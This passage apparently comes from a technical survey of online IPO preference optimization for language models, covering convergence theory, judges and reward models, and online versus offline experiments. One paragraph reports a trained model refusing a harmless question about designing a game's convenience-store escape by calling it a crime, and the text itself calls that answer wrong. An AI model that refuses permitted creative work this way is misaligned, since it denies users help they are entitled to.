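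Zhou and colleagues also use EGPO to approach the equilibrium of the unregularized game. With a uniform π_ref and τ = ε/(4 log n), exact updates reduce the two players' total possible gain from switching policies to at most ε, in a number of steps that grows roughly like 1/ε. Cai and colleagues criticize this general approach because the developer has to choose τ in advance to suit the length of the run, and because the guarantee covers only the end of the run, not every policy along the way.

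### Why on-policy pairs slow convergence

Zhou and colleagues compared these algorithms in simulations with ten responses, each with its own logit. They filled the preference table with uniformly random probabilities, drew the logits of π_ref from a normal distribution and computed every gradient exactly. At each τ, all the algorithms used the same learning rate. They measured progress by the duality gap, the total that the two players could gain by switching to their best responses. This gap is zero only at the equilibrium.

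EGPO's duality gap fell in a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as expected under linear convergence. Online IPO with uniformly sampled pairs, which is exactly online mirror descent, performed almost as well at larger τ, and EGPO's advantage was greatest at τ = 0.01, the smallest value. Both results fit the theory above. Zhou and colleagues remark that mirror descent did well despite having only an average-iterate guarantee, but the proofs for small constant steps explain why.

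Online IPO in its original form, with both responses drawn from the current policy, did not converge linearly in these runs, even with exact gradients, because its gradient contains the factor π(y). With the learning rate ητn/4, uniform pairs reduce the error in every response's logit at the same rate, ητ, while on-policy pairs reduce it at the rate ητ × nπ(y). This makes no difference near the equilibrium of the 80–20 circle, where nπ(y) = 1 for all three responses, and the step limit of η = 5 applies to both versions. In most games, the equilibrium makes some responses very rare, so on-policy pairs correct the logits of those responses slowly.

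If a response is as likely as the best one under π_ref but its win rate is 0.1 lower, its equilibrium probability at τ = 0.01 is at most e^(−10), or about 0.000045. With ten responses, on-policy pairs correct the error in its logit at least 2,200 times more slowly than uniform pairs do. A larger learning rate can't fix this, because it would make the steps for the common responses too large. Nash-MD-PG, which has the same weighting, converged in these simulations only when τ was large.

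Slow convergence is different from cycling. Near the equilibrium, on-policy online IPO always converges if its steps are small enough. Write S for the matrix diag(π∗) − π∗π∗ᵀ and M for the table of margins. For very small steps, the errors x in the logits change in the direction

−τSx + SMSx

The first term shrinks the error in every direction that affects the policy. The second only rotates it, because SMS, like M, is antisymmetric. Sampling from the current policy therefore changes how fast each error shrinks without making the equilibrium unstable.

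This calculation doesn't show that on-policy training reaches the equilibrium from a distant starting point. The mirror descent proofs don't show this either, because they require steps that treat rare and common responses alike. Slow progress on rare responses matters mainly when the current policy almost never produces a response that is common at the equilibrium. If the response is also rare at the equilibrium, an error in its logit hardly affects the model's answers.

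## How is online IPO run on a language model?

The convergence results assume exact win rates and a separate adjustable logit for every response. With a language model, developers instead sample a few responses, have a preference model compare them and take a gradient step. Calandriello et al. and Zhou et al. both tested online IPO this way. Both its success and the equilibrium it targets depend on choices that the equations don't specify, such as the type of judge and the treatment of response length.

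### One training step

For each prompt in a batch, the current policy writes two responses, y and y'. The preference model reads both and returns p, its estimate of the probability that people prefer y. The policy and a frozen copy of π_ref then compute the log-probabilities of both responses, which together give the shift in log-odds, h. Calandriello and colleagues weight the loss for each possible label by its probability, which gives the average loss derived earlier. Multiplied by τ and without its constant, it becomes

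loss on the pair = τh² − (2p − 1)h

The slope of this loss is 2τh − (2p − 1), which is zero when h = (p − 1/2)/τ. With p = 0.8 and τ = 1, the target for h is 0.3. If h is already 1.1, the slope is 1.6, so the step lowers h and reduces the advantage of y, even though the judge prefers y. At h = 1.1, training has tripled the odds of y over y', while the target is an increase of only 35%.

Using p directly also removes a source of noise. At h = 0, the slope in this example is −0.6. A single random label would give a slope of −1 with probability 0.8 and +1 with probability 0.2, which has the same average but sometimes moves the policy in the wrong direction.

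A preference model may also favor whichever response comes first. Online IPO cancels this bias on average, because both responses come from the same policy and are equally likely to appear in either order. For example, if the model gives y a probability of 0.8 of being preferred over y' when y comes first and 0.6 when y comes second, the average gradient uses the mean, 0.7.

### The 2024 summarization experiment

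Calandriello and colleagues trained a T5X model with 770 million parameters to summarize news articles, starting from a version already fine-tuned on example summaries. A preference model with 3 billion parameters compared the summaries. It had been trained on 92,820 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, not news articles.

Each run took 30,000 steps with 32 prompts per step, or nearly two million sampled responses, at a default learning rate of 10⁻⁴. At the reported speed, a run takes about a day and a half on 16 of Google's TPU chips. The comparison included online versions of IPO, DPO and SLiC, along with IPO-MD, Nash-MD-PG and ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) on a reward model. SLiC replaces the squared loss with a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − τh). PaLM 2, a larger Google model that was not used in training, picked the better of two summaries.

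The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which PaLM 2 preferred the method in the row to the method in the column, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| | IPO-MD | Online DPO | Online SLiC | Nash-MD-PG | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 51.5 (2.4) | 60.8 (3.8) | 60.8 (2.5) | 62.1 (3.0) | 79.1 (1.2) |
| IPO-MD | – | 60.0 (2.8) | 59.4 (2.0) | 60.8 (2.6) | 77.8 (0.4) |
| Online DPO | 40.0 (2.8) | – | 49.3 (4.0) | 52.0 (4.1) | 72.7 (2.0) |

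The standard deviations come from training each method with three random seeds and comparing every run of one method with every run of the other, on 2,000 prompts each time. The nine comparisons are not independent, since they involve only three runs per method. Even so, online IPO's lead over online DPO is nearly three standard deviations, while its lead over IPO-MD is less than one. In a separate sweep at a lower learning rate, mixing in some of π_ref usually helped IPO-MD, but in the main results it gave IPO-MD no advantage over online IPO.

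RL was tuned less than the other methods. For each of the others, Calandriello and colleagues tried τ at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10, with mixing weights of 0.125 and 0.25 where the method had one, and saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. They kept the checkpoint that did best against a fixed RL model. Online IPO had 75 candidate checkpoints, whereas they had chosen the RL model from only six values of τ, by its performance against the starting model after 10,000 steps. Retraining with new seeds and testing on fresh prompts removes some of the luck in this selection, but RL still had fewer chances to do well, so the 79.1% is weaker evidence than it looks.

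The best τ was 1 for online IPO and IPO-MD but 0.008 for Nash-MD-PG, which is outside the reported search range. Nash-MD-PG also used a lower learning rate. Because the values of τ were so different, the two methods had very different target equilibria. The 62.1% is therefore a comparison between two tuned systems, not between two ways of computing the same policy.

Calandriello and colleagues conclude that online IPO and IPO-MD are "closer to a Nash optimum" than the other methods, but beating five particular opponents doesn't establish this. Measuring each model's distance from an equilibrium would require searching for the opponent that does best against it, and the distance would depend on τ.

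### The 2025 test on Gemma

Zhou and colleagues ran a second comparison with gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with about two billion parameters, on prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. They fine-tuned one copy on ordinary instructions as π_ref and another on public preference data as the judge. All methods trained for ten epochs, or passes through the prompts, with τ = 0.1 and responses of up to 64 tokens. The comparison included magnetic preference optimization (MPO), another method for finding the regularized equilibrium.

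| Method | Best win rate over π_ref | Win rate over on-policy online IPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD-PG | 55.2% | 38–39% |
| Online IPO, on-policy pairs | 66.8% | – |
| MPO | 71.9% | 57–59% |
| Online IPO, near-uniform pairs | 72.8% | 58–59% |
| Nash-MD | 72.9% | 60–62% |
| EGPO | 77.4% | 65–66% |

The ranges cover the two best checkpoints of each method. On-policy online IPO beat Nash-MD-PG 61–62% of the time, almost the same rate as in the summarization experiment, though the task, models and settings differed.

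Zhou and colleagues approximated uniform sampling by drawing responses from the current policy at a temperature of 2, choosing each token from the ten most likely. This temperature takes the square root of the ratios between token probabilities, so a token 81 times as likely as another becomes only nine times as likely. The responses are more varied but still readable. However, they are far from uniform, and a response that needs a token outside the top ten can never appear. The sampler also changes with the policy. The result therefore supports using more varied pairs, but it doesn't test the exact mirror descent update that uniform pairs would give.

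Near-uniform pairs also cost more than on-policy pairs, because their labels require a third response and a second comparison.

Zhou and colleagues used the same judge for training and evaluation, so the win rates measure how well each method fit that judge's preferences. They tested on 100 prompts with ten responses each and did not report how results varied across training seeds. EGPO's lead over on-policy online IPO is large enough to take seriously, but the 0.1-point difference between Nash-MD and near-uniform online IPO is too small to show that either is better.

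They also see a sign of non-transitive preferences, because MPO beats Nash-MD directly but has a lower win rate over π_ref. These results still form a consistent ranking rather than a cycle, since MPO beats Nash-MD and both beat π_ref.

A high score from the judge isn't enough, as one of the EGPO model's sample outputs shows. The prompt is a question about how to design the escape in a game about robbing a convenience store. The model generates a response that calls designing such a game a crime and suggests a puzzle game instead. Training had made the model more cautious, but this answer is wrong.

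### A reward model in place of a preference model

Online IPO needs a value of p for each pair, and developers often have only a reward model. According to Hugging Face's *Online DPO Trainer*, the manual for a trainer in the widely used TRL library, users can choose a pairwise judge or reward functions, but not both. Either can supply the labels for online IPO, but they may lead to different equilibria.

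The Bradley–Terry formula, p = σ(r(y) − r(y')), is one way to turn rewards into probabilities. Another is to always label the response with the higher reward as the winner. This sets p to 0 or 1, so a 51% preference has the same effect as a unanimous one. The same happens when a language model compares two responses and always returns the one it ranks higher. Drawing labels at random with probability p avoids this, since the labels still average to p.

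The earlier example with A, B and C shows how much this can matter. People prefer A to B and A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time. With a uniform π_ref and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium for each judge is:

| Judge | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model that returns the true p | 0.636 | 0.305 | 0.059 |
| Judge that always picks the majority's choice | 0.987 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Bradley–Terry reward fitted to equal numbers of each comparison | 0.354 | 0.615 | 0.031 |

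The majority judge makes the policy nearly deterministic and almost erases the difference between B and C. The reward model ranks B first, because B wins more comparisons in total and a single score can't represent both A's narrow wins and B's large one. These are calculations, not experiments, but they show that replacing the judge can change the resulting policy even if the optimizer works perfectly.

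Small adjustments to the reward have similar effects. For example, the TRL trainer can penalize responses that reach the length limit without ending. The penalty may be sensible, but it changes the preferences that define the game.

### Summed or averaged log-probabilities

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Some implementations of preference losses divide this sum by the number of tokens, so that long responses don't dominate. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for TRL's offline trainer, lists an IPO loss and, separately, a DPO loss with this normalization. A developer can't tell from the setting name "ipo" alone whether the code divides by the number of tokens, which is worth checking before copying a value of τ between programs.

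In the online IPO loss, averaging changes the resting point. If |y| is the number of tokens in y, the same least-squares argument as before gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(|y| [p(y ≻ π) − v]/τ)

where v is the break-even win rate, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. If every response has L tokens, this is the regularized Nash equilibrium with τ/L in place of τ. At τ = 1, responses of 50 tokens would therefore lead to the equilibrium for τ = 0.02.

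When response lengths differ, averaging generally does not produce an equilibrium of the original game at any τ. Suppose two responses both have win rates 0.1 above v, and τ = 1. Training multiplies the probability of a 20-token response by about 7, and that of a 60-token response by about 400. If both win rates are equally far below v, the longer response's probability shrinks by a larger factor. Averaging therefore adds a new dependence on length.

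This may help explain the summarization results. With summed log-probabilities, the equilibrium at τ = 1 changes the odds between any two responses by at most a factor of 2.7, so it can't raise the odds of beating any opponent by more than that. Online IPO beat RL 79.1% of the time, or odds of 3.8 to one. An exact equilibrium could do this only if the starting model beat RL at least 58% of the time. That seems unlikely, because Calandriello and colleagues chose the RL model for its results against the starting model.

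The trained model had probably moved farther from π_ref than the equilibrium at τ = 1 allows. Averaging over tokens would explain this, since it would make τ = 1 act like τ = 0.033 for 30-token summaries. Alternatively, training may not have settled at the equilibrium, or the evaluation may have sampled at a low temperature, which exaggerates small differences in probability.

### The mixture in IPO-MD

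The implementation of IPO-MD also differs from its theory. In the theory, whole responses come from the geometric mixture of π and π_ref. Sampling from it exactly would require summing the mixture's weights over all possible continuations at each token. Calandriello and colleagues instead mix the two models' next-token probabilities, rescale them to sum to one, sample a token and repeat.

The repeated rescaling changes the distribution. Suppose a response has two tokens, and both models assign equal probability to a and b as the first token. After a, they assign the same probabilities to the next token. After b, one model gives two options probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the other reverses them. With β = 0.125, 63% of responses from the true mixture start with a, because the mixture favors responses that are likely under both models. In the token-by-token version, 50% do.

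If training converges, the policy is still a best response to the distribution that produced the pairs. But the proof that the mixture is an equilibrium, at regularization strength τ/(1 − β), applies only to the true mixture. The practical algorithm also has to run both models for every token it samples.

### What errors in the judge cost

Even a perfect optimizer finds the equilibrium of the judge's preferences, not people's. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* that regularization limits the damage from the judge's small errors. They measure the damage by how far the policy's payoff falls below 1/2 against its worst opponent under people's true preferences. In their model of preferences, this gap is at most proportional to the square of the judge's error.

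The main idea also works without their model. Let π̂ be the judge's exact equilibrium, and let ε be the judge's largest error in estimating a response's win rate against π̂. Let π be the worst opponent under the true preferences, and let d be the sum, over all responses, of the absolute difference between a response's probabilities under π and π̂.

According to the judge, no opponent can push the payoff of π̂ below 1/2, so any true gap must come from the judge's errors. These errors cancel when π̂ plays itself, and they can account for a gap of at most εd against π. But π also pays a KL penalty for differing from the policies around it, and the curvature of this penalty means that the gap must be at least τd²/2. Combining the two bounds gives

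gap ≤ 2ε²/τ

At τ = 0.1, an error of 0.05 allows a gap of up to 0.05, while an error of 0.01 allows only 0.002. Without the penalty, the bound would shrink only in proportion to ε. So stronger regularization makes the policy less sensitive to the judge's mistakes, but also keeps it closer to π_ref.

This is difficult because ε covers every possible response, including strange ones the judge was not trained on. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each response has a known list of d features and that preferences depend on products of the two responses' features. This model allows cyclic preferences, but it is simple enough that the average error on the policy's own responses limits the error elsewhere. A neural preference model has no such guarantee, and its accuracy can fall as the policy's responses move away from the model's training data.

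Another analysis covers a learner that keeps updating its estimate of the preferences and playing the resulting equilibrium. If the available responses vary enough to reveal all the features, the sum of its gaps over T rounds grows only about as fast as (log T)². The bound also grows with the fourth power of the number of features, a factor of 100 million for 100 features. So although the bound implies fast learning as rounds accumulate, it doesn't guarantee that a developer would need few comparisons.

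### Whose preferences the judge represents

A single judge also leaves one organization in charge of the preferences. In *EGGROLL-IPO*, Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues propose a way for many people to contribute their own preferences and computing power to one shared model. The method uses an evolution strategy, which tests many random changes to the model's parameters and moves toward those that score well. Each participant sends back one number instead of a large gradient.

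EGGROLL, the underlying optimizer, can handle very large numbers of such changes. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) used it to train a small language model with up to 1,048,576 variants on one GPU. However, the largest run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as a baseline trained with gradients.

EGGROLL-IPO uses the online IPO loss as the score. Lamerton and colleagues report that, in three controlled experiments on cyclic preferences, the effect of irrelevant alternatives and convergence on whole sequences, it did better than a score of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They aim for the maximal lottery, a voting rule that corresponds to the equilibrium without regularization. Online IPO approaches it only when τ is small, because the penalty at large τ keeps the policy close to π_ref.

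Participants who use the loss as a score also need to score their variants on pairs sampled from the shared model. If each variant produced its own pairs, the evolution strategy would bring back the distortion that the stop-gradient removes in ordinary training.

### Good responses that the policy never samples

The judge can only reward responses that the policy produces. Suppose everyone prefers one answer to all others, but π_ref produces it only once in 100 billion samples. At τ = 0.01, that answer's log-odds are 50 higher at the equilibrium than under π_ref, which makes it almost certain. But the policy would probably never produce it in any realistic amount of training, so the judge would never get to compare it with another response.

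*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* proves a result of this kind for INPO, the iterative mirror descent method that also samples from the current policy. In the worst case, the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially in 1/τ. At τ = 0.01, it has at least a 90% chance of making no real progress if the batch size times the number of rounds is below about 1.8 billion. At τ = 0.1, the bound is almost uninformative. Online IPO is likely to have the same problem because it also learns only from responses its policy produces. A neural network may do better than the worst case if learning from similar responses makes the rare response more likely.

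The paper's remedy, called ENPO, adds a second policy, the explorer, which searches for responses that the existing comparisons give little information about. It also adds a term that keeps each new policy close to the last one. In theory, this removes the exponential dependence on 1/τ, but the search takes too much computation for a language model. A simpler version, DENPO, uses an approximate explorer.

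The paper reports tests of DENPO and INPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with 805 prompts, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The starting model scored 34.8%.

| Step size relative to the default | τ | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 53.7% | 52.0% |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 52.1% | 52.6% |
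| 4 | 0.00125 | 46.3% | 57.6% |
| 8 | 0.000625 | 30.2% | 58.3% |

DENPO was no better than INPO at the default step size, but with larger steps it improved while INPO fell below the starting model. With each method at its best setting, DENPO led by 4.6 points. The standard deviations over three training runs were 1.0 for DENPO and 0.4 for INPO.

The pattern fits the earlier theory that large steps can destabilize mirror descent. Even the default step size of about 133 is thousands of times larger than the convergence proofs allow at this τ. But DENPO adds both exploration and a term that stabilizes training, and the table doesn't show their separate effects. The training preferences also came from a scalar reward model, so the experiment didn't test exploration when preferences are cyclic.

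## How does online IPO differ in practice from offline IPO?

Three papers, all written largely at Google DeepMind, compare online IPO with offline IPO on language models, and online IPO did better in each. The reason is only partly clear. Online training needs a judge, and the judge's preferences may reflect information that the fixed dataset doesn't contain, so a fair test has to separate the effect of fresh samples from the effect of the judge.

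### One loss, two sources of pairs

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, came closest to isolating the effect of online data, by keeping the IPO loss and changing only the source of the pairs. Their four datasets cover summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chat Arena, where people compare chatbots side by side. For each dataset, they trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the original labels. They used this "golden" model in place of human judges, both to relabel every pair before training and to score the finished models afterwards.

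For offline IPO, Tang and colleagues trained a policy with 770 million parameters directly on the relabeled pairs. For online IPO, they first trained a proxy judge of the same size on those pairs, then used it to label new pairs generated by the policy. Both methods relied on the same preference data, and the judge can't add information to it, so it isn't obvious that using one should help.

Tang and colleagues scored each policy by its win rate against a fixed strong policy, as decided by the golden judge. They plotted this win rate against the KL divergence from π_ref, because a method can look better merely by moving farther from the starting model. At equal divergence, online IPO generally had a higher win rate than offline IPO, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The lead was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two. They searched over three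 learning rates, three values of τ and two training lengths for offline IPO, but used one setting for all the online runs, with τ = 0.1 and 4,000 steps.

Part of online IPO's lead may come from the opponent used in the scoring. Tang and colleagues scored the policies against one trained with online IPO on the golden judge's labels. Online IPO's equilibrium policy is a best response to itself, whereas offline IPO maximizes the win rate against the data policy μ. Here μ was close to π_ref, because they had fine-tuned the starting model on both responses of every pair.

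A calculation shows that this can matter. Suppose a judge ranks a very large number of responses in a fixed order and always picks the higher-ranked of two, and π_ref produces all the responses equally often. The judges in the experiment also returned only a winner, not a probability. At τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy has a divergence of about 2.7 from π_ref. An offline IPO policy with the same divergence would win 43% of the time against the equilibrium policy, which scores 50% against itself. Against π_ref, however, the offline policy would win 97.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the equilibrium policy.

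Those figures are for exact optimization, and the second half of the prediction doesn't seem to hold in real training. Calandriello and colleagues varied τ for online and offline versions of IPO and DPO on summarization. The online versions did much better against both a model trained with reinforcement learning and the starting model. So the choice of opponent can't be the whole explanation, although this experiment did not compare policies at equal divergence.

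The setting also favored online training, as Calandriello and colleagues point out. The starting model already wrote good summaries, so the judge could reward good responses from the first step. The mismatch between the Reddit posts in the preference data and the news articles in the evaluation probably also hurt the offline runs.

### The same pairs in a different order

Online training might do better simply because it covers more responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every response pair from an online run, with the proxy judge's label, and used them as a dataset for offline IPO. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the starting model and every update are the same. They then shuffled the pairs, which changed the order but kept the coverage.

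Training on the shuffled data did little better than training on the ordinary offline dataset, except on Chat Arena, where it came close to online training. Coverage alone therefore explains most of the gap between online and offline training on Chat Arena, but little of it on the other datasets.

In an online run, each pair consists of responses that the current policy is likely to generate. Shuffling the pairs changes this. Early in training, while the policy still resembles π_ref, it may train on responses that only a much later policy would generate, and near the end it may train on comparisons between weak responses that it no longer generates.

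The match needn't be exact. As Tang and colleagues increased the shuffling, performance stayed the same at first and then dropped clearly. Individual runs are fragile, though. When the researchers tried to replay an online run, one or two missing batches made the learning curves diverge sharply. Lightly shuffled runs presumably followed different paths too, but they ended with policies of similar quality.

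### Training on pairs from a strong policy

Low-quality responses do not seem to fully explain why offline IPO performs worse. Tang and colleagues sampled both responses in each pair from the final online policy and had the golden judge label them. Offline IPO trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model and remained far below the policy that generated the responses.

They say existing theory fails to predict this result. According to the closed form, offline IPO finds the best response to the data policy, which they interpret as one step of improvement over it. The best response is not always an improvement, because the KL penalty can keep it close to π_ref, and it may then lose to a data policy that has moved much farther away. But if the online policy had reached the equilibrium for the same judge and τ, it would have been its own best response, so by the formula,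 offline training on its samples should have reproduced it instead of falling nearly back to the starting model.

Tang and colleagues conjecture that the formula fails because it assumes a data policy that gives every response some probability. In practice, a dataset from a strong policy contains almost none of the responses that the starting model usually gives. In a small example, this gap in the data is enough to produce the effect.

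Suppose π_ref gives an ordinary answer 99% of the time and each of two good answers, G₁ and G₂, 0.5% of the time. Everyone prefers G₁ to G₂ and prefers both to an ordinary answer. The data policy produces G₁ and G₂ about equally often and an ordinary answer once in a million samples. With unlimited data and τ = 0.1, the closed form predicts a policy that gives a good answer 90% of the time.

A dataset of a few thousand pairs would probably contain no ordinary answers. It would show that G₁ beats G₂, but not that either beats an ordinary answer. If each answer has its own logit, gradient descent then raises the logit of G₁ by 2.5, lowers that of G₂ by 2.5 and leaves those of the ordinary answers unchanged. The resulting policy gives a good answer only 6% of the time, even though it was trained only on good answers.

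Two more datasets support this explanation. One paired responses from the starting model with responses from the online policy after 800 steps. The other paired responses from the online policy after 800 steps with its responses after 4,000 steps. Both had a clear contrast in quality, but the first gave better results. Its pairs compare what the policy already does with something better. Tang and colleagues similarly conclude that offline data should be close to the starting model. Their original dataset was close to it and proved hard to improve on.

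Missing responses can't explain the whole difference between online and offline IPO, though. The shuffled data included pairs from every stage of the online run, yet training on it didn't match online training on most tasks.

### Better at ranking, worse at writing

A trained policy can also be used to rank two responses. The sign of h(y, y'), the shift in log-odds between them, shows which one training has favored. Offline policies ranked 60–70% of the original pairs correctly. Online policies ranked fewer than half correctly but wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, Tang and colleagues found almost no correlation between ranking accuracy and win rate.

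The loss sets a target only for the difference between two responses, so the winning response can become less likely during training. At τ = 0.1, a single label sets a target of 5 for h. A policy meets this target if the winner's log-probability rises by 5 and the loser's stays the same, or if the winner's falls by 10 and the loser's falls by 15. In the experiments, the winning responses in the dataset became less likely under every method, and the decline was steepest for offline IPO.

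The lost probability must go to responses outside the dataset. If some of them are bad, offline training has no label to correct the mistake. An online policy that shifts probability to a bad response will soon sample it, and the judge can mark it down. This explanation fits the results, although the experiments don't isolate it as the cause. Online training still can't learn from responses that the policy never samples, a limit that the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) also stresses.

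Ranking accuracy also provides some evidence on whether online training reaches the equilibrium. At the equilibrium, h(y, y') equals the difference between the two responses' win rates, divided by τ. If the judge ranks all responses in one order, two samples from the policy differ in win rate by a third on average, so at τ = 0.1 the size of h averages about 3.3. A policy at the equilibrium should therefore easily rank its own samples as its judge does.

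None of the trained policies could rank its own samples significantly better than chance, and Tang and colleagues infer that all of them were probably far from optimal. They checked the rankings against the golden judge, so the proxy judge's errors explain part of the shortfall. They don't explain all of it, because the proxy judge was clearly more accurate than the policies on pairs from the online run. Online IPO can thus produce a much better model than offline IPO without getting near the policy the theory describes.

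### Other losses and larger models

The IPO loss pushes the probability of one response up and the other down, which might make it unsuitable for fixed data. Tang and colleagues tested this on three of the tasks with a simpler loss that trains the policy to imitate the winner of each pair and ignores the loser. Online training still did better on two tasks, but on Chat Arena offline training did about as well, or slightly better at high divergence.

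With this loss, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. Coverage therefore seems to explain the gap when the policy only imitates winners, but not when it also learns from losers. This fits the explanation above, because imitation can't meet its target by making both responses less likely.

Imitation has a different weakness because it depends on the quality of the winners. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) compares online and offline training on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Online DPO did better than offline DPO there too, but offline imitation did better than online imitation on all five measures, because the preferred images in the dataset were usually better than the ones the model generated quickly during training.

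Larger policies narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Tang and colleagues trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, using the same proxy judge. On two of the three tasks, training on shuffled online data came much closer to online training as the policy grew. Ordinary offline IPO caught up more slowly, and on Chat Arena the trend was unclear. The larger policies also trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps, so size wasn't the only difference. All of these models are small by 2026 standards, so the results don't show whether the gap would persist in a much larger one.

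### Over-optimization

With both methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy diverged further from π_ref. This is over-optimization, in which training keeps improving an imperfect measure of quality after real quality has begun to decline. The imperfect measure is the proxy judge for online IPO and the limited set of labels for offline IPO.

Tang and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the golden judge's on pairs from successive stages of an online run. The judge became less accurate as the policy moved away from the responses in the judge's training data. Fresh samples solve one problem of offline training, but they also lead the policy to responses that the judge evaluates less reliably.

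A stronger judge should delay the decline. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a large language model as the judge and tracked DPO's win rate against the starting model. Offline DPO's win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO's was still rising when the run ended at around 12,000.

### Human ratings with a stronger judge

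Guo and colleagues also ran the only one of these experiments in which people directly rated online IPO against offline IPO. They trained the extra-small version of PaLM 2 to summarize Reddit posts. For the online runs, the large version of PaLM 2 chose the better of two summaries. Three raters then scored the trained models' summaries from 1 to 5 and picked the best.

| Method | Online wins | Ties | Offline wins | Quality, online | Quality, offline |
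|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 3.84 | 2.93 |
| DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% | 3.85 | 3.23 |

IPO gained the most in quality from online training, mainly because its offline version scored lowest. The sample may have been as small as 54 comparisons, since 35 wins, 17 ties and 2 losses would give the percentages for IPO, as would any multiple of those counts. Even in a sample that small, such a lopsided difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

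The offline runs used human labels from the dataset, while the online runs used the judgments of a much larger model. Because the labels changed along with the responses, the ratings don't isolate how much of the gain came from sampling.

In another test, Guo and colleagues repeated online DPO with judges of three sizes and compared each result with offline DPO, using Google's Gemini Pro as the evaluator. Online DPO won 82.1% of the time with the large judge, 46.7% with the small judge, and 35.8% with an extra-small judge the same size as the policy. On this task, training on fresh samples labelled by a weak judge worked worse than training on old samples labelled by humans. Tang and colleagues found an advantage for online training with a judge no larger than the policy, but they had trained that judge on the dataset's preferences, whereas Guo and colleagues only prompted theirs.

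Length is a smaller concern. Online training produced much longer responses, and people and models often favor longer ones. When Guo and colleagues grouped summaries by length, online DPO still received higher human ratings within each group. They don't report the same check for IPO.

### How much does the judge contribute?

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) asked whether offline training could have the benefit of a judge without new samples. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, they compared offline DPO with iterative DPO, which generates new pairs in rounds. They call the separate preference model "a key factor" in the iterative method's advantage.

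The main experiment in the paper that proposed DP3O used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and a preference model of the same size, trained on the same pairs. A larger reward model simulated human preferences. DP3O itself is offline. It keeps the original responses but replaces each label with a blend of that label and the preference model's probability. If the preference model gives the winning response only a 60% chance of being preferred, the blended label trains the policy toward a weaker preference than the original label would.

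The table shows the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Method | Source of the labels | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Dataset | 63.3% |
| DP3O | Dataset and preference model's probabilities | 68.0% |
| Iterative DPO | The policy itself | 66.8% |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model, winner only | 72.7% |
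| Iterative DP3O | Preference model's probabilities | 74.3% |

DP3O recovers about half of the 9.4-point gap between offline and iterative DPO, while new samples labeled by the policy itself recover a little over a third. These results make a good case that the preference model matters. Sampling still helps once the better labels are in place, since iterative DP3O does 6.3 points better than DP3O.

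A preference model can provide better labels than the pairs it was trained on, because its probabilities smooth out random errors in individual labels. A preference model that outputs a single score per response is also less able to memorize noise than a policy trained with DPO. When Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on random labels, the DPO policy memorized the labels almost perfectly, while the preference model did not fit them.

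The experiment with shuffled data is evidence that the proxy judge doesn't account for most of online IPO's advantage. The shuffled pairs carried the same judge labels that had worked in the online run, yet offline IPO gained little from them on most tasks. Zhang and colleagues say that earlier studies overlooked the quality of the reward model. But Tang and colleagues did measure the proxy judge's accuracy, found it higher than the policies', and showed that its labels alone weren't enough.

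The two results are compatible because the experiments used the judge differently. The proxy judge for IPO returned only a winner, which discards the information about weak preferences that DP3O uses. In iterative DPO, the judge also chose the best and worst of eight responses, which gives a good judge more influence than labeling a random pair does. IPO's loss was also designed to limit the damage from labels that look unanimous, so it may gain less than DPO from softer ones. Neither experiment tested soft labels with offline IPO.

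*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers some separate evidence that recording only which response wins discards information the judge could provide. In the paper's tests, an AI judge's scores agreed with people more than its choices between two responses did, and a method that used the scores outperformed the online training of Guo and colleagues.

A judge can also do harm if many of its labels are wrong. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 30% of the training labels, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, by 54.4% to 49.1%, and DP3O scored highest at 59.6%. When they flipped 45%, which made the labels almost random, offline DPO scored 37.6% and iterative DPO only 11.3%, far below the starting model. Each round of iterative DPO amplified the judge's mistakes, while offline DPO's fixed dataset limited how far they could spread.

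### What sampling and judging cost

Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence leaves out the extra computation that online IPO requires. Offline IPO needs neither a judge nor new responses, while one of the 4,000-step online runs by Tang and colleagues used about 128,000 new pairs, or 256,000 responses. Their judge also compared every pair in both orders, which doubled the number of evaluations.

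Calandriello and colleagues used half as many chips for their offline experiments as for their online ones. Zhang and colleagues report training times of 0.92 hours for offline DPO, 1.55 for DP3O and 2.67 for iterative DPO. Iterative DPO took almost three times as long as offline DPO for a gain of 9.4 points, and DP3O took about 70% longer than offline DPO for half that gain. These times are for DPO in three rounds and won't carry over exactly to online IPO, which samples at every step.

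Tuning adds to the extra work that online IPO requires, because an offline search over learning rates and values of τ can reuse the same labels for every run, while an online search has to generate and judge new pairs each time.

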